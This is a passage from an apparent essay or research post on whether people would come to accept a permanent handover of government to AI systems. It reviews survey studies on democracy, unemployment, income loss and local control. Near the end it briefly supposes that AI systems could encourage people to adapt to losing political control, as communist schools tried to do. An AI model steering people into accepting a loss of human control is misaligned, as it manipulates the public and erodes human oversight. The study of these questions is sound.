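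### Years lived under democracy

Two larger studies deal with political control more directly. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015), in *Political economy. On the endogeneity of political preferences*, analysed 380,000 survey answers from 104 countries. They compared people in the same country and year who had spent different lengths of time under democracy, and found that support for democracy grows with experience of it. About eight and a half more years under democracy raised support as much as having secondary rather than only primary education.

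Acemoglu and colleagues used surveys from 110 countries and found a smaller effect. Ten more years of democracy raised an index of support for it by about 4% of a standard deviation. At that rate, it would take about fifty years to match the gap between people who finished high school and people who didn't. The two studies compare slightly different levels of education, but their results still leave a lot of doubt about how quickly people's views respond.

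They also seem to disagree about dictatorships. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln says in *Love for democracy takes time*, Goethe University Frankfurt's summary of the 2015 study, that people come to accept any political system, including an autocracy, the longer they live in it. Acemoglu and colleagues find little sign that people come to support even successful autocracies.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the basic comparison can't distinguish whether living under democracy raises support for democracy or living under autocracy lowers it. If two people are the same age and one has spent ten more years under democracy, the other has spent ten more years under autocracy. Only a decline in support under autocracy would show people adapting to a loss of control.

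Acemoglu and colleagues classify each year of a country's history by whether the country was a democracy and whether it did well on growth, corruption, peace or public spending. Ten years under a successful democracy raised support for democracy by between 4% and 8% of a standard deviation compared with ten years under a successful autocracy. Years under an unsuccessful democracy generally had no significant effect.

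Failing democracies did not gain support, as they should have if people simply grew attached to whatever system they had. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people learn from experience what democracy can deliver. People who had lived under successful democracies were more likely to reject the claim that economies run badly under democracy, which is a change in belief. A woman could become much keener on elections in this way without any change in $b$, just as a chatbot could change her view of AI government by changing what she expects it to achieve.

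The record of autocracies gives some reason to doubt that decades of excellent AI government would win people over by its results. In a 2022 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues found that people who had lived under economically competent autocracies were no less likely to support democracy, contrary to the common idea that fast growth has made people in China stop wanting it. Fear might distort answers given inside an autocracy, though the direction isn't always obvious, because many autocrats call their own system a democracy. But Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results for immigrants, whose experience of democracy depended on where they came from and when they left. Most of these immigrants would have had less to fear from the government they grew up under.

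One question in their index is unusually close to the disputed case. Respondents rated a system in which experts, not the government, make decisions "according to what they think is best for the country". Time spent under democracy increased opposition to this system by more than twice as much as it increased opposition to rule by the army or by a strong leader. The wording implies that the experts mean well but not that they are competent, so it is unclear whether people object to losing control or expect bad decisions.

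### Losses people don't get used to

Studies that follow the same people for years can show how long a loss continues to affect their satisfaction. In *One man's rags are another man's riches*, Burchardt (2004) used ten years of British data to compare people with the same income but different income histories. Over the longer term, people whose income had fallen to a given level were less satisfied with their finances than people who had always been at that level, while those whose income had risen to it were no more satisfied than people who had always been there. People seemed to adapt to gains much more than to losses. Over a single year, however, even people whose income had just risen were less satisfied than people whose income had stayed the same.

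If the same were true of a handover to AI, people would soon take their fivefold consumption for granted but go on missing the control they had lost. With $b=1$ in the formula above, satisfaction would settle at −2.3 instead of returning to 0, because the gain in consumption would no longer raise it. The higher consumption would still be worth a great deal to them, as they would discover if they lost it. Satisfaction data can therefore make a handover look more harmful than it is, as well as hide the harm it does.

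Losing a job is one of the clearest cases of weak adaptation. In "Back to Baseline in Britain", Clark and Georgellis (2013) found that people adapted quickly and completely to marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and the death of a spouse, but not to unemployment. "Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction", by Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004), followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that, on average, people who lost their jobs didn't fully return to their earlier satisfaction even after they found work again.

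This counts against the idea that people can get used to anything. But unemployment takes away income, company and status along with control over one's working life. "Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment" (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they officially retired, although their daily lives hardly changed. Much of the harm of unemployment apparently came from not doing what society expected of them. After a handover to AI, nobody would expect citizens to run the country, so losing control might feel more like retiring than like being laid off.

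Surveys across countries also link satisfaction to freedom. In "Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness" (2008), Ronald Inglehart and colleagues found that happiness rose in 45 of 52 countries between 1981 and 2007, and that it rose most where people increasingly felt free to choose how to live. Respondents reported how much choice and control they felt they had over their lives. But cheerful people may feel freer whatever their circumstances, and citizens in the disputed case could truthfully report feeling a lot of choice and control.

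Swiss data come closer to collective control. In "Happiness, Economy and Institutions" (2000), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that people were happier in cantons where citizens had more power to decide policy by referendum. Foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them, benefited less. This difference suggests that people value having a say as well as the policies that result, which is the distinction the disputed case depends on. But later researchers using a different Swiss survey found no robust link between direct democracy and satisfaction after allowing for cultural differences between regions.

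### From dictatorships and layoffs to a comfortable handover

None of these people lost control in the way the disputed case describes. East Germans lost it to a government that spied on them and left them poorer than their neighbours, and unemployed people usually lose income as well. These hardships may explain their resentment more than the loss of control does, so we could overestimate how much people would mind a handover that made them rich.

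East Germans could also watch West German television every evening and see what they were missing, and most people living under autocracies today know that other countries hold elections. If AI systems governed everywhere, people would find such alternatives only in history books. AI systems could also encourage people to adapt, as communist schools tried to do with much cruder tools.

Denmark's municipal reform is one closer parallel to a comfortable loss of control, though on a much smaller scale. In 2007, the country merged most of its municipalities, cutting the number from 271 to 98. Many people's share of control over local decisions shrank, apparently for good, while they went on living in one of the richest and best-run countries in the world. "Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy" (David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew, 2011) compared residents of merged municipalities with residents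 of unmerged ones and found that the mergers made people less confident that they could understand local politics and take part in it.

This could be an early step towards caring less, since people may lose interest in things they don't feel able to do. But Lassen and Serritzlew measured confidence, not how much people valued having a say, and Danes kept their votes. Their result is compatible with $b$ falling, staying the same or rising.

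People might adapt less to a permanent handover than to a dictatorship, which its subjects can hope to outlive. Knowing that the handover was permanent might make them resent it more, though they might equally stop thinking about it. The evidence from autocracies also suggests that good results alone don't make people stop wanting a vote, although no autocracy has offered its citizens anything like a fivefold rise in consumption along with competent, peaceful government.

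Together, the studies make it likely that a long period under AI government would change some of what people want from politics, probably over decades rather than years. They don't show how far $b$ would fall, or whether it would fall at all. A drop from 1 to 0.1 is possible, but nobody has observed one. To detect such a drop, researchers would need private answers from the same people before and after they lost control.
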